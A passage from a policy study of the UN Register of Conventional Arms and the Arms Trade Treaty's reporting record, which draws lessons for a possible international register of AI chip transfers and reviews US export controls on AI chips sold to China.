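China is the clearest case of a government that stopped reporting for an openly political reason. It took part in the Register's first years but suspended its participation in 1998 because the United States had begun to include arms sales to Taiwan in its submissions in the mid-1990s. China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces and considers these sales illegitimate, so it objected to their appearance in a UN register of transfers between states.

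China sent no data for 1997 to 2005. In September 2007 it said it would resume reporting because the United States had stopped listing its arms sales to Taiwan, and it then submitted data for 2006. Wezeman and colleagues describe the current rule as covering only transfers between UN member states, which excludes Taiwan.

The settlement brought a major arms importer and exporter back to the Register, but it also removed official data about one of the world's most dangerous military rivalries. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the UN does not ask it for a report that could fill the gap. The sales continued, but readers have to find them in other sources.

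China's absence was not visible in the total number of states reporting, which peaked at 124 while China was absent because dozens of small states were sending nil reports. When China resumed reporting for 2006, it added one submission to the total, which began to fall sharply soon after.

The same dispute would be much harder to avoid in a register of AI chips. The arms register could leave out Taiwan as a customer and still cover most of the trade. But Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so a chip register without Taiwan's exports would miss the first border crossing for much of the supply.

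## Compulsory reporting, a partial recovery and the US withdrawal (2013 to 2026)

While submissions to the Register were falling, governments made similar reports compulsory under a separate agreement, the Arms Trade Treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014 as the first binding global agreement on the trade in conventional arms. *Status of Participation*, a presentation by the head of the treaty's secretariat, lists 118 parties as of August 2026 (Solmirano, 2026). The treaty's record shows how much difference a legal duty to report makes.

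### A duty built on the Register's form

The treaty's drafters took most of their reporting scheme from the Register. According to *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, a Stimson Center study (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), each party must report its arms exports and imports for the previous calendar year, and it may send the same information that it gives the Register. Parties can use their own definitions of the seven main categories, but these can't cover less than the Register's.

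| | The Register | The Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | All UN members, voluntarily | Parties to the treaty, as a legal duty |
| Deadline | 31 May | 31 May |
| Weapons | Seven categories, with small arms on a separate form | The same seven, with small arms as a full eighth category |
| Holdings and national production | Invited | Not covered |
| What counts | Deliveries | Deliveries or authorisations |
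| Unit | Number of items | Number of items or their financial value |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone, unless the state restricts it to other parties |

The treaty gave small arms the equal status that the Register's expert groups never agreed on, but it also lets governments disclose less. Under Article 13(3), reports "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information". The article requires the secretariat to distribute the reports to the parties but does not require anyone to publish them.

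Some of this latitude exists because reporting is compulsory. In guidance quoted by Stohl and Bramlett, the treaty's working group on reporting explains that the template allows financial values because of the "more binding nature" of the requirement. A government with something to hide could report a value instead of withholding the entry. The Register had less need for this option because a government could choose not to send the form.

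Parties can report either deliveries or authorisations, which makes it harder to compare an exporter's and an importer's reports of the same transfer. An exporter can report a licence for 40 vehicles while the importer reports the 15 that arrived, and both will have followed the rules. Of the 22 parties that publicly reported exports of major weapons for 2024, twelve gave deliveries, four gave authorisations, three gave a mixture and three didn't say which.

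### What the legal duty achieved

At first, most parties met the duty to report. For 2015, the first year it applied, 53 of the 61 parties that owed a report (87 percent) sent one, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation by an official of the treaty's secretariat. For 2018, reports came from 72 of the 92 parties that owed one, while SIPRI could find only 43 submissions to the Register from the whole UN membership.

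The reporting rate has since fallen to 69 percent for 2024 and 61 percent for 2025. The 2025 figure will probably rise, because it dates from less than three months after the deadline. The rate for 2017 was 54 percent at the same stage and eventually reached 75 percent.

Newer parties account for much of the decline. As of March 2026, the overall reporting rate for 2024 was 68 percent, but the rate among the 61 original reporting parties was 83 percent, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). Many newer parties have no established system for controlling arms transfers, so they have little data to draw on.

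In October 2025, Stohl and Bramlett counted 23 parties that had never sent a required report. Guinea, Grenada and three other Caribbean states each had ten overdue. Seventeen of the 23 were among the UN's least developed countries or small island states. Togo and the Central African Republic had sent their first reports by August 2026. Many of the others probably lack the staff or interest to report, as happened with the Register, and making reports compulsory doesn't solve either problem.

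The treaty's record on openness is worse. Control Arms (2026), the campaign group that runs the ATT Monitor, found that 68 percent of parties had reported for 2024 by its cut-off date, but only 23 percent had sent a report detailed enough to be "meaningfully transparent". States kept 31 percent of that year's reports from the public, according to the secretariat's figures, so only about 47 percent of parties reported publicly. The share of reports kept private was 8 percent for 2015 and peaked at 35 percent for 2020.

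Even some public reports are incomplete. In 15 of the 50 that Stohl and Bramlett examined for 2024, states said they had left out sensitive information, often because of the war in Ukraine. Poland omitted its donations to Ukraine, and the Netherlands did not say how many F-16 combat aircraft it had sent there.

Governments that dislike disclosure are less likely to join the treaty, which may explain part of its success. By October 2025, 62 parties had also reported to the Register for 2024, compared with six of the roughly 80 UN members outside the treaty.

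The small-arms figures are better evidence that the duty itself mattered. Guedes Gonçalves Costa and Holtom found that 58 parties reported small-arms transfers in the treaty's first year of reporting, while only 23 UN members volunteered such data to the Register. At least 35 governments therefore reported figures under the treaty that they did not give to the Register. Before 2015 only nine African states had ever reported small-arms transfers to the Register, and eight more have done so since.

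The duty doesn't apply to the largest exporter, the United States, which signed the treaty but no longer intends to join. A Russian diplomat said in October 2026 that Russia doesn't plan to join either, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *Россия отказалась присоединяться к Международному договору о торговле оружием* (2026). The parties among the 50 largest exporters accounted for only about 43 percent of the arms trade in 2021–25, according to Solmirano's figures.

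The voluntary Register is sometimes more open than the treaty. Ten parties kept their treaty reports for 2024 from the public but let the UN publish their Register submissions for the same year. China was one of them, and its public submission listed exports of major weapons. Stohl and Bramlett suggest that some of these governments may not want to publish their small-arms exports, which the treaty requires them to report and the Register treats separately.

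In a chip register, governments could plausibly use the exemption for commercially sensitive information to withhold almost any figure, because so few companies sell the chips.

### One report for both schemes

In a 2022 resolution, the UN General Assembly expressed concern at the low number of submissions to the Register and recalled that treaty parties could send the Register the same data they report under the treaty. The parties had made this easier in 2021 by adding a tick-box to the treaty's reporting template. By ticking it, a government allows UNODA to base a Register submission on its treaty report. The treaty's secretariat passes the ticked reports to UNODA in batches. States first used the box in 2022, for transfers made in 2021.

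The table shows the secretariat's figures as of August 2026. The Register column adds the submissions in the Register's online database to those on a separate UNODA web page.

| Year of the transfers | Treaty reports | With the box ticked | Submissions to the Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 31 | 65 |
| 2022 | 80 | 35 | 79 |
| 2023 | 81 | 41 | 72 |
| 2024 | 78 | 41 | 76 |
| 2025 | 70 | 41 | 72 |

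The last row gives the 2026 count so far, 72 submissions by 23 August. UNODA instead counts submissions by the year they were sent, and it has revised its figures. It first reported 62 for 2022 and 72 for 2023. Its disarmament yearbook for 2024 raised the 2023 figure to 74 and gave 65 for 2024. A diplomatic note from UNODA (2026) gives 71 for 2024 and 75 for 2025. The recovery is clear on any of these counts, but small changes from one year to the next don't mean much.

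States ticked the box on 41 treaty reports for 2024, equal to more than half of that year's 76 Register submissions. That proportion overstates the tick-box's contribution to the recovery, because some states that tick it, such as Germany and Sweden, had already been reporting to the Register for decades.

The Register's total rose from 54 submissions sent in 2015 to 68 for 2024 by October 2025. This net rise of 14 equals the combined increase from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean. In 2015, African states sent no submissions and states in Latin America and the Caribbean sent eight. For 2024, Stohl and Bramlett list eight from Africa and 14 from Latin America and the Caribbean.

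Of those 22 African, Latin American and Caribbean states, 16 had ticked the box on a public treaty report. The box can explain all 14 extra submissions if none of the other six states were new to the Register, but only eight if all six were. It therefore probably added about eight to 14 submissions a year, or between a tenth and a fifth of the total. The 2025 expert group, quoted by Stohl and Bramlett, likewise concluded that treaty reports had raised participation in regions where it had been low, particularly Africa and Latin America.

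The box can't explain the rise from 71 submissions in 2024 to 75 in 2025, because the number of reports with the box ticked was the same in both years. Promotion may also have helped. UNODA and UNIDIR held online training workshops in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 offered them in French and Spanish for the first time. Many of the returning states use those languages, so some of the recovery that the calculation attributes to the box should be credited to the workshops.

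Some of the additional submissions contain very little. Costa Rica, Guyana, Iceland, Mexico and Panama all ticked the box for 2024, but none of their treaty reports named the countries that supplied their imports, so nobody can match those imports with exporters' reports. Half of the 46 parties that publicly reported imports for 2024 listed only small arms, so higher participation doesn't necessarily reveal more about tanks or aircraft.

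Still, the tick-box is probably the improvement to the Register that takes the least work, because officials who have already filled in the treaty's form don't have to provide anything more. A chip register could similarly let governments reuse the data they collect for export licensing, although it would then count licences unless officials also recorded deliveries.

### The American withdrawal

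On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the Register. The order, published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register, as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), requires agencies to act as soon as possible. For UN bodies, it defines withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law".

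The Register has no membership to withdraw from, so the order presumably means that the United States will stop sending submissions and stay away from the expert groups.

Nobody has publicly explained why the administration objects to the Register in particular. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* says that the 66 bodies work against American interests or deal with important issues ineffectively. It criticises climate policies and "global governance" but doesn't mention arms reporting. The list also includes UN Water and an international study group on lead and zinc, which suggests a broad withdrawal more than a specific objection to the Register.

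The United States may have stopped reporting before Trump signed the order. It was not among the 68 states that had reported their 2024 transfers by 5 October 2025, three months before the signing, though it could have submitted a late report after that date.

It is unclear whether Washington has sent anything since January 2026, as the treaty secretariat's count of submissions for 2025 doesn't name the states. It is also unclear how other governments responded to the withdrawal, but there is no sign in the submission counts that many followed. The Register had 72 submissions for 2025 by late August 2026, compared with 68 for 2024 at a later point in 2025.

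The order doesn't list the OSCE, so official American figures may still appear there. But SIPRI's researchers noticed more secrecy in 2025 about American arms for Ukraine, so other official sources may also be getting less complete.

### Does the Register still capture 90 percent of the trade?

UNODA's estimate of around 90 percent depends on a handful of large exporters, so it can hold even when few states take part. SIPRI (2019) cited a UN figure of over 90 percent when participation had dropped to record lows.

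According to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), the United States accounted for 42 percent of major arms exports in 2021–25, followed by France with 9.8 percent and Russia with 6.8 percent. None of the three was on Stohl and Bramlett's list of states that had reported 2024 transfers to the Register by October 2025. Iran was the only other state among the 25 largest exporters missing from the list. The remaining 21 together accounted for about 39 percent of world exports.

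Importers' reports can restore some of the lost data. Japan, for example, received 3.9 percent of the world's arms imports and got 95 percent of them from the United States, so a complete Japanese submission would reveal American deliveries equal to about 3.7 percent of world trade. The same calculation for every state on the list that was also among SIPRI's 40 largest importers gives about 25 percentage points of the American share of 42 percent.

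That is too optimistic, because the treaty reports of Canada, the Netherlands and Poland listed no imports of major weapons. Without these three, the figure drops to 22 points. Ukraine, Israel, Kuwait and Thailand also reported to the Register but may have listed only exports. If so, the figure drops to 15 points. Importers' reports could restore another two or three points of French and Russian exports.

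| Who reports | Approximate share of world arms exports covered |
|---|---|
| The 21 large exporters that had reported for 2024 by October 2025 | 39% |
| The same exporters, plus importers' reports of American, French and Russian deliveries | 56–64% |
| The same exporters plus France and Russia, with importers' reports of American deliveries | 70–77% |
| The same exporters plus France, Russia and the United States | 97% |

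These estimates are rough because they apply five-year averages to a single year and assume that every state on the list reported all its exports. SIPRI also counts some equipment that the Register leaves out, such as ground-based air-defence systems. Eight more submissions for 2024 had arrived by August 2026, and one from a large exporter would change the result considerably.

Even so, the UN's figure looks reasonable only if the United States reports. If every other large exporter reports but the United States does not, the Register would cover roughly three-quarters of the trade. The submissions available in October 2025 covered closer to three-fifths.

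Importers' reports also restore data on the transfers that matter less for building confidence. They mostly come from American allies in Europe and the Pacific, many of which publish a good deal about their purchases anyway. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which received about a quarter of American exports, had not reported for 2024. The United States now supplies 77 percent of Saudi imports, so other suppliers' submissions could no longer make up for a missing Saudi report as they did in 1993.

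A chip register would be even more vulnerable to losing one member, because fewer countries supply advanced chips. Importers' reports could make up for the loss only if the main buyers took part, including the ones an exporter's rivals most wanted to know about.

### An online archive and the next review

In February 2026, UNODA told governments that it would publish their submissions in the online database instead of in the Secretary-General's yearly report. It presented the change as part of UN80, a UN-wide reform programme. Submissions made with the online reporting tool appear in the database automatically, so they should be available sooner than they were in the yearly report.

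The disadvantage is that readers now depend on an archive that has been incomplete. The treaty's secretariat counted 79 submissions for 2022 transfers, but 15 of them, almost a fifth, were on UNODA's separate web page and not in the database. For 2025, four of 72 were missing from the database.

The next expert group is due to review the Register in 2027 and 2028, and the January 2026 order seems to rule out an American member. The remaining members might find it easier to agree without an American veto, but the United States, the largest exporter, would have no say in rules that the Register needs it to follow.

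## Whether the register built confidence or restrained arms purchases

The UN has judged the Register more kindly than outside researchers have. In the foreword to a 2003 expert group report, the Secretary-General credited it with "discouraging excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms". *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Wezeman 2003) reviewed the Register's first ten years and concluded that it had achieved few of its practical goals, though it had helped to make openness about arms transfers a norm.

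The Register might have revealed transfers that outsiders didn't know about, calmed rivals, restrained purchases, or led governments to expect openness of one another. There is decent evidence that it revealed some transfers and spread a habit of publishing, but very little that it calmed rivals or prevented a purchase.

### What outsiders learned

SIPRI compiles its database of arms transfers from public sources, so it is a useful benchmark for judging what the Register newly disclosed. If a transfer appears in the Register but not in the database, most people outside the governments involved probably did not know about it before.

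Laurance and colleagues compared SIPRI's list of arms transfers for 1992 with the Register. SIPRI's list had more than 800 entries and the Register had 192, but SIPRI also counted licensed production, orders awaiting delivery, and equipment that the Register leaves out, such as radars and transport aircraft. Without these, SIPRI's list had 143 entries, fewer than the Register.

Some of the Register's extra entries were unguided rockets, which SIPRI doesn't count, but others were previously unknown transfers. Romania listed artillery and armoured vehicles it had sent to Moldova. The Register also revealed France's 175 artillery pieces for Saudi Arabia, the Bulgarian sale to Syria and the Chinese sale to Iran.

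The submissions also corrected SIPRI's estimates. SIPRI thought the United States had delivered 50 of the 150 armoured personnel carriers it was sending to Greece, but both governments reported that all 150 had been delivered. SIPRI had also recorded 36 second-hand American attack aircraft as delivered to Argentina, but neither government listed them, and later sources indicated that they would arrive in 1993.

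Governments left some training aircraft out of their reports in the first year. Until 2002, according to Wezeman, the United States also did not report most of the weapons it leased or lent, so most of the warships it transferred to other countries never appeared in the register.

Laurance and colleagues judged that the Register's first year had produced "only a few real surprises", though significant ones. A decade later, Wezeman cited Angola's imports and China's exports as examples of transfers that the Register had made easier to follow. Public sources already covered most other transfers, often in more detail. SIPRI's researchers could identify at least 85 of the entries for 2001, more than two-fifths, as second-hand weapons. Governments had mentioned in only three entries whether the weapons were new or used.

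The submissions became more informative. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, France began in 1996 to name the weapon models it exported, Britain began in 1997, and the United States followed.

Wezeman and colleagues argue that an official figure is a firmer basis for talks, even when the numbers are already public. Malaysia's submission for 2021, for instance, listed six attack helicopters from the United States and 48 missiles from Norway. Malaysia named the helicopter model, so neighbours could see that the helicopters had limited capabilities. It described the missiles only as "surface-to-surface", but other public sources suggest that they were advanced long-range anti-ship missiles. A neighbour could cite the submission when asking the Malaysian government about the missiles, without revealing anything its own intelligence service knew.

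The argument is sound but somewhat weaker than it was. Wezeman pointed out in 2003 that many governments were already publishing official data elsewhere. Russia, for instance, has never listed exports to Algeria or Egypt in the Register, although other official Russian sources clearly identify them.

### When accurate figures mislead

Greece and Turkey, NATO members and longtime rivals, reported the largest tank imports of the Register's first decade. Wezeman compared those imports with estimates of each country's total tank stock from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook published by a London research institute.

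| | Tanks imported in the Register's first years | Total stock in 1991 | Total stock in 1996 | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 897 | 1,879 | 1,735 | −144 |
| Turkey | 966 | 3,783 | 4,280 | +497 |

The rivals Greece and Turkey each imported more than 800 tanks, but Greece was replacing old tanks and ended up with fewer, while Turkey's stock grew by only about half the number it imported. The Register's import figures could not show these changes because they cover the tanks a country receives but not those it scraps. In their confidential exchange through the OSCE, European governments avoid this problem by reporting additions, removals and the resulting total.

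The same mistake would be easy to make with AI chips. If data centres retire old chips quickly, counting only imports will overstate how fast a country's stock is growing.

### Did it calm rivals?

In the clearest case of one government reacting to another's entry, China stopped reporting for nearly a decade in protest at a US entry that listed Taiwan as a recipient. According to Wezeman, the United States tried to placate China by describing the recipient as "the Chinese province of Taiwan", but China still did not report. The Chinese armed forces may have learned something from the number of weapons, but the entry made relations worse.

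Examples of reassurance are much harder to find. Wezeman and colleagues wrote their 2024 study partly to persuade South East Asian governments to report again, so they had a strong reason to mention any case in which a submission had eased a neighbour's suspicions. They explain how Malaysia's entry could help other states but don't describe any government that it reassured. Some governments may still have been reassured without saying so publicly, since officials often raise such matters in private.

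Countries in the Middle East, the region that prompted the Register, have made little use of it. In 2003 Wezeman found that Israel and Jordan were almost the only countries there reporting, and that Iran had stopped in 1998. In the Register's first year, 51 transfers could not be cross-checked because one side had sent no submission, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa accounted for 23 of them.

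The League of Arab States still raises the 1991 objection that the register leaves out weapons of mass destruction, but Wezeman doubts that including them would lead Saudi Arabia or Syria to take part. Most of the League's members did not report even for 1992, before this dispute became prominent.

Exporters' reports have revealed many of these countries' purchases, but they are a poor substitute for reports from the countries themselves. Part of the reassurance is supposed to come from a government's willingness to volunteer information about its own forces, and an exporter's report can't demonstrate the buyer's willingness.

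### South East Asia in the 1990s

South East Asia was a fairer test. Its governments were buying modern aircraft and ships, several had maritime disputes with one another, and most reported to the register, with seven of the region's ten states sending submissions for 1996. Gill and Mak (1997) argued in their edited collection, *Arms, Transparency and Security in South-East Asia*, that the region was particularly well placed to make progress on openness.

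The Register did give diplomats in South East Asia something to discuss. In 1994 the first meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue between the region's states and outside powers, called on all its members to take part in the Register eventually. That March the Philippines had proposed a regional register of arms and military spending, modelled on the UN's, to keep the region's purchases from becoming an arms race. A Malaysian defence minister, Najib Razak, also called for one.

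But these governments were used to settling their differences quietly, by consensus and often in pairs. Mak thought a register open only to the region's governments would suit them better than a public one. When the Singaporean leader Lee Kuan Yew suggested that Malaysia and Singapore let each other inspect their military installations, Malaysia's defence minister replied that inspections were too sensitive and that announcing purchases publicly was enough.

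Mak described Singapore as a place where "virtually anything military would be secret", yet Singapore later sent more submissions to the Register than any of its neighbours. A government can evidently report its imports for decades without becoming open about its armed forces in general, so regular reporting is weak evidence of trust.

Better information also would not have removed all the reasons the region's governments had to buy weapons. Russ Swinnerton, another contributor to the collection, lists several that would have remained, including the need to patrol newly recognised economic zones at sea, growing maritime trade, old rivalries and uncertainty about how long American forces would stay. Early in 1995 China placed territorial markers on islets at Mischief Reef that the Philippines claimed, and a proposal to spend $2 billion on upgrading the Philippine armed forces followed. The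 problem was that the Philippines could do little about the ships China already had, not that it had misjudged how many China was buying.

Knowledge of a neighbour's arsenal could help sell weapons. Swinnerton quotes a report that American industry officials defended a sale of advanced air-to-air missiles to Thailand partly by pointing out that Malaysia had bought Russian fighters equipped to launch a similar missile. The officials didn't need the Register to know this, but the case supports the 1991 experts' warning that publishing a purchase may encourage another.

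In a 2019 study of arms flows to South East Asia, Wezeman still saw a risk that outsiders would misunderstand why states there acquire weapons and what their "red lines" are. More frequent reporting would have done little to reduce this risk, because the register's form has no column for a government's reasons.

### Nowhere to discuss a build-up

Edward Laurance, who contributed a chapter to Gill and Mak's collection, set out what a register would need if it were to prevent arms build-ups from leading to war:

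- Governments submit data in a common format.
- Analysts have a tested theory of how build-ups lead to conflict.
- They turn the theory into warning signs that they can look for in the data.
- Governments meet regularly to discuss the data and question one another.
- They have policies ready for a build-up that they agree is dangerous, such as an embargo or negotiated limits.

Only the first of these was working reasonably well in 1997, and Laurance blamed the poor performance of the rest mainly on the lack of a forum. UN staff could ask a government to correct an obvious error in its form, but nobody had the job of asking why it needed the weapons. The General Assembly's First Committee or the UN Disarmament Commission could have done this. Expert groups met regularly, but their job was to review the Register's rules.

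Laurance says that Egypt, India and Pakistan took part at first, despite tense borders, because they fully expected such a forum, but lost enthusiasm when it became clear that the major suppliers didn't want one. This matters because the Register was meant to help states like these. But disappointment didn't stop India and Pakistan from reporting their transfers for many more years.

A forum would also have needed some idea of which build-ups to worry about. The 1991 resolution had left that open, and the Conference on Disarmament later failed in its task of defining an "excessive and destabilizing" accumulation.

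Wezeman uses Iraq to show why this is difficult. After the invasion of Kuwait, almost everyone agreed that Iraq had bought far too many weapons. During the 1980s, however, its suppliers had considered the same deliveries stabilising because they helped Iraq hold back revolutionary Iran. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which paid for some of the deliveries, had thought so too. If the Register had existed in 1985, the governments most at risk from Iraq's arsenal might have approved of the figures.

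Researchers have tried to write more objective tests. Gill proposed listing the tasks that each South East Asian navy and air force needed to perform, then asking whether a purchase suited those tasks. Brunei, for example, needed to defend and patrol its waters but not to project power far from home. Gill considered 11 types of ship and aircraft, and only aircraft carriers and the supply ships that support fleets on long voyages had no use except projecting power. Frigates, submarines and strike aircraft could also be used for defence, so his method left most of the difficult cases for governments to discuss.

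The region's governments were willing to accept much stronger procedures for nuclear weapons. In December 1995 all ten signed a treaty making South East Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The treaty set up a commission of foreign ministers and allowed for requests for clarification and fact-finding missions. Because it banned nuclear weapons outright, an inspector would only need to establish whether a state had any. Every state has a right to some conventional arms, so the argument there is over how many are too many.

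A forum on AI chips would face a worse version of the problem with conventional arms, because the chips are largely civilian goods and governments have not agreed on how many would be dangerous.

### Did it restrain purchases?

UNODA says that openness about arms can encourage restraint and slow military build-ups. Wezeman concluded in 2003 that the Register had not contributed to any reduction in arms transfers and that even identifying build-ups from its data was difficult. He based this on the Register's design and record rather than on a statistical test. Gill and Mak had called in 1997 for considerably more theoretical and empirical work on whether openness improves security.

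Simple comparisons of reporting and purchases are unreliable. South East Asia's share of world arms imports peaked in 2008–2012, after reporting there had fallen. In their 2020 study of arms procurement, Wezeman and colleagues note that the global volume of transfers was 20 percent higher in 2015–2019 than in 2005–2009, a period in which participation in the Register also fell. Both trends are consistent with the idea that reporting restrains purchases, but SIPRI's researchers give a more direct explanation for South East Asia: governments there felt less secure, in large part because of China's claims in the South China Sea.

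Comparing countries with one another has a different flaw. Wezeman observed that many of the states that reported were in regions such as Europe, the Pacific and the Caribbean, where war between states seemed unlikely. If a study found that these states bought fewer weapons than others, the most likely reason would be their lower risk of war.

### Did it spread a norm of openness?

The Register's influence is easiest to trace in the agreements that copied it. In June 1995 the Organization of American States urged its members to take part in the Register and share their submissions with one another. In 1999 its members adopted the Inter-American convention on arms acquisitions, which took effect in 2002. As Kytömäki and colleagues explain, the convention uses the Register's seven categories for annual reports on trade. It gives parties 90 days to report a weapon after it enters service, a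 much shorter deadline than the Register's. OSCE members agreed in 1997 to exchange data on transfers using the Register's categories and format, and the negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty later used the Register as a model.

The Register has a weaker link to the national reports that many governments now publish on their arms exports. Wezeman credits it with strengthening the case for openness in countries that had hardly debated the subject. But he traces the European Union's 1998 code of conduct on arms exports partly to guidelines that the five permanent members of the Security Council drew up in 1991, before their talks broke down. The EU's reports also cover licences, which states have never been asked to report to the Register. Parliaments and journalists were also pressing for information, so some of the national reports would probably exist without the Register.

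The Register's openness to the public seems to have been an afterthought. The 1991 resolution did not say explicitly that the public should see the data. When Wezeman examined submissions at the UN in 1993, he could take notes but not photocopies. The UN decided soon afterwards to publish them, but he could not establish why.

Large exporters have changed the most. UNIDIR found in 2022 that all of the 20 largest had published export data through the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty, compared with only a handful 30 years earlier, but it did not think the two schemes had clearly established a norm of public reporting. Bromley and Wezeman counted 170 states that had published some data on arms transfers over 25 years, but many did so for only one or a few years.

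One sign of a norm is that governments feel they must explain breaking it. China gave a reason when it suspended its reports, and later resumed them. Most governments that stopped reporting have given no public reason, and the American order of January 2026 contained none specific to the Register. So publishing arms exports has become normal for most large exporters, but importers can stop reporting without much embarrassment.

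The agreements that copied the Register may now be helping to sustain it. In the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the Secretary-General's advisers found that transparency measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone. They said the Register had retained its value through cooperation with related schemes such as the Arms Trade Treaty. They also warned that such measures weaken when states abandon the agreements they are linked to, so the Register could lose this support.

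### What would settle the argument

Defenders of the Register can fairly say that reassurance leaves little evidence. Military staffs don't announce that they have lowered their estimate of how many tanks a neighbour has, and no database lists the weapons that governments decided not to order. Laurance points out that the expert groups got officials who were used to trading accusations to negotiate a text together. These benefits may be enough for a scheme that cost the UN a few salaries and some computers.

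Critics can reply that the states with the most worrying arsenals mostly stayed away, and that the others told foreign intelligence services little they didn't already know. They can add that a benefit nobody can observe can't be tested. After more than thirty years, one would expect at least a few retired officials to recall a submission that changed their minds about a neighbour.

The critics have the better case that the Register neither built confidence between rivals nor restrained arms purchases. But their evidence mostly shows that the Register was never equipped to achieve these aims, and it doesn't show that a better-designed register would fail.

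Government archives could narrow the disagreement. If declassified intelligence assessments showed that a state had lowered its estimate of a rival's forces after reading the rival's first submission, defenders would have an example of the register building confidence. Records of a diplomat asking about an entry and getting a useful answer would also support their case. To show restraint, they would need evidence that a government had cut or cancelled an order because of what it had read in the register. If the archives of several pairs of rivals contained none of this evidence, the critics' view would be much harder to dispute.

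A good statistical study would compare pairs of rivals before and after both began to report. Researchers would still need to separate the effect of reporting from any improvement in relations that may have led the two governments to start. The UN workshops of the early 2000s might help researchers do this, because they probably persuaded some governments to report for reasons unrelated to their military plans. But many of the states that reported in those years sent nil reports, and researchers can't measure restraint in a country that was not buying major weapons.

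## What is already recorded about AI chip transfers (2022 to 2026)

Governments and companies already record many AI chip transfers, mainly because the United States has restricted sales to China since 2022. These records exist to enforce the restrictions, so most are confidential and cover only restricted sales.

### American export rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences for AI chips. It claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so its rules can apply to a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States. A company applying for a licence has to state what it wants to sell, how many and to whom. BIS has no application on file for sales that don't need a licence.

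The first US controls, in October 2022, required licences for the most powerful chips going to China. Nvidia then designed versions for the Chinese market that fell just within the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules and extended them to more countries. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) explains that the tightening was meant to restrict China's access further. A Chinese company also needs a licence for chips it wants to install outside China. BIS restated this requirement in 2026, according to the legal commentary *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

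In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule also capped the total computing power that many countries could import, so BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country, which would have been close to a confidential national register. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

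### Licences and deliveries to China

In April 2025, the United States halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet the earlier limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

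Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case whether to license exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. It previously presumed that it would refuse. Makers may ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as they ship to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 300,000 H200s within the United States, for example, it could send at most 150,000 to China and Macau. BIS needs both totals to enforce this limit, so applicants must state how many units they have shipped in the United States. They must also list any customers from China and seven other places who would use the chips remotely.

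An American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment before the shipment leaves the United States, so these chips pass through American customs even if they were made in Taiwan. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year, so adding up the approved sales would take little work.

However, approved sales can be very different from deliveries. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, but he gave no number, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler's description also covered Hong Kong.

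China was also controlling imports through case-by-case licences, and by August it had approved the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was understood to have an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A register based on American licences could have shown 200,000 chips for these two buyers when hardly any had arrived. It might also have listed them all under China, though most were meant for data centres elsewhere.

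China also has reason to limit imports, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In late 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers don't appear in American licences or Chinese import licences.

Both governments now have official records of the same H200 sales, so they could produce matched reports. There is no sign that they have compared their records.

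### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in a foreign data centre even if it would have needed a licence to import them. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

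On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring exporters to get a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list includes more than 20 countries, among them China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

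The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (the US measure of a chip's computing speed), or about 760 Nvidia H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

A data centre that already provides this much computing to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If operators comply, BIS will have the first official record of how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad from larger providers.

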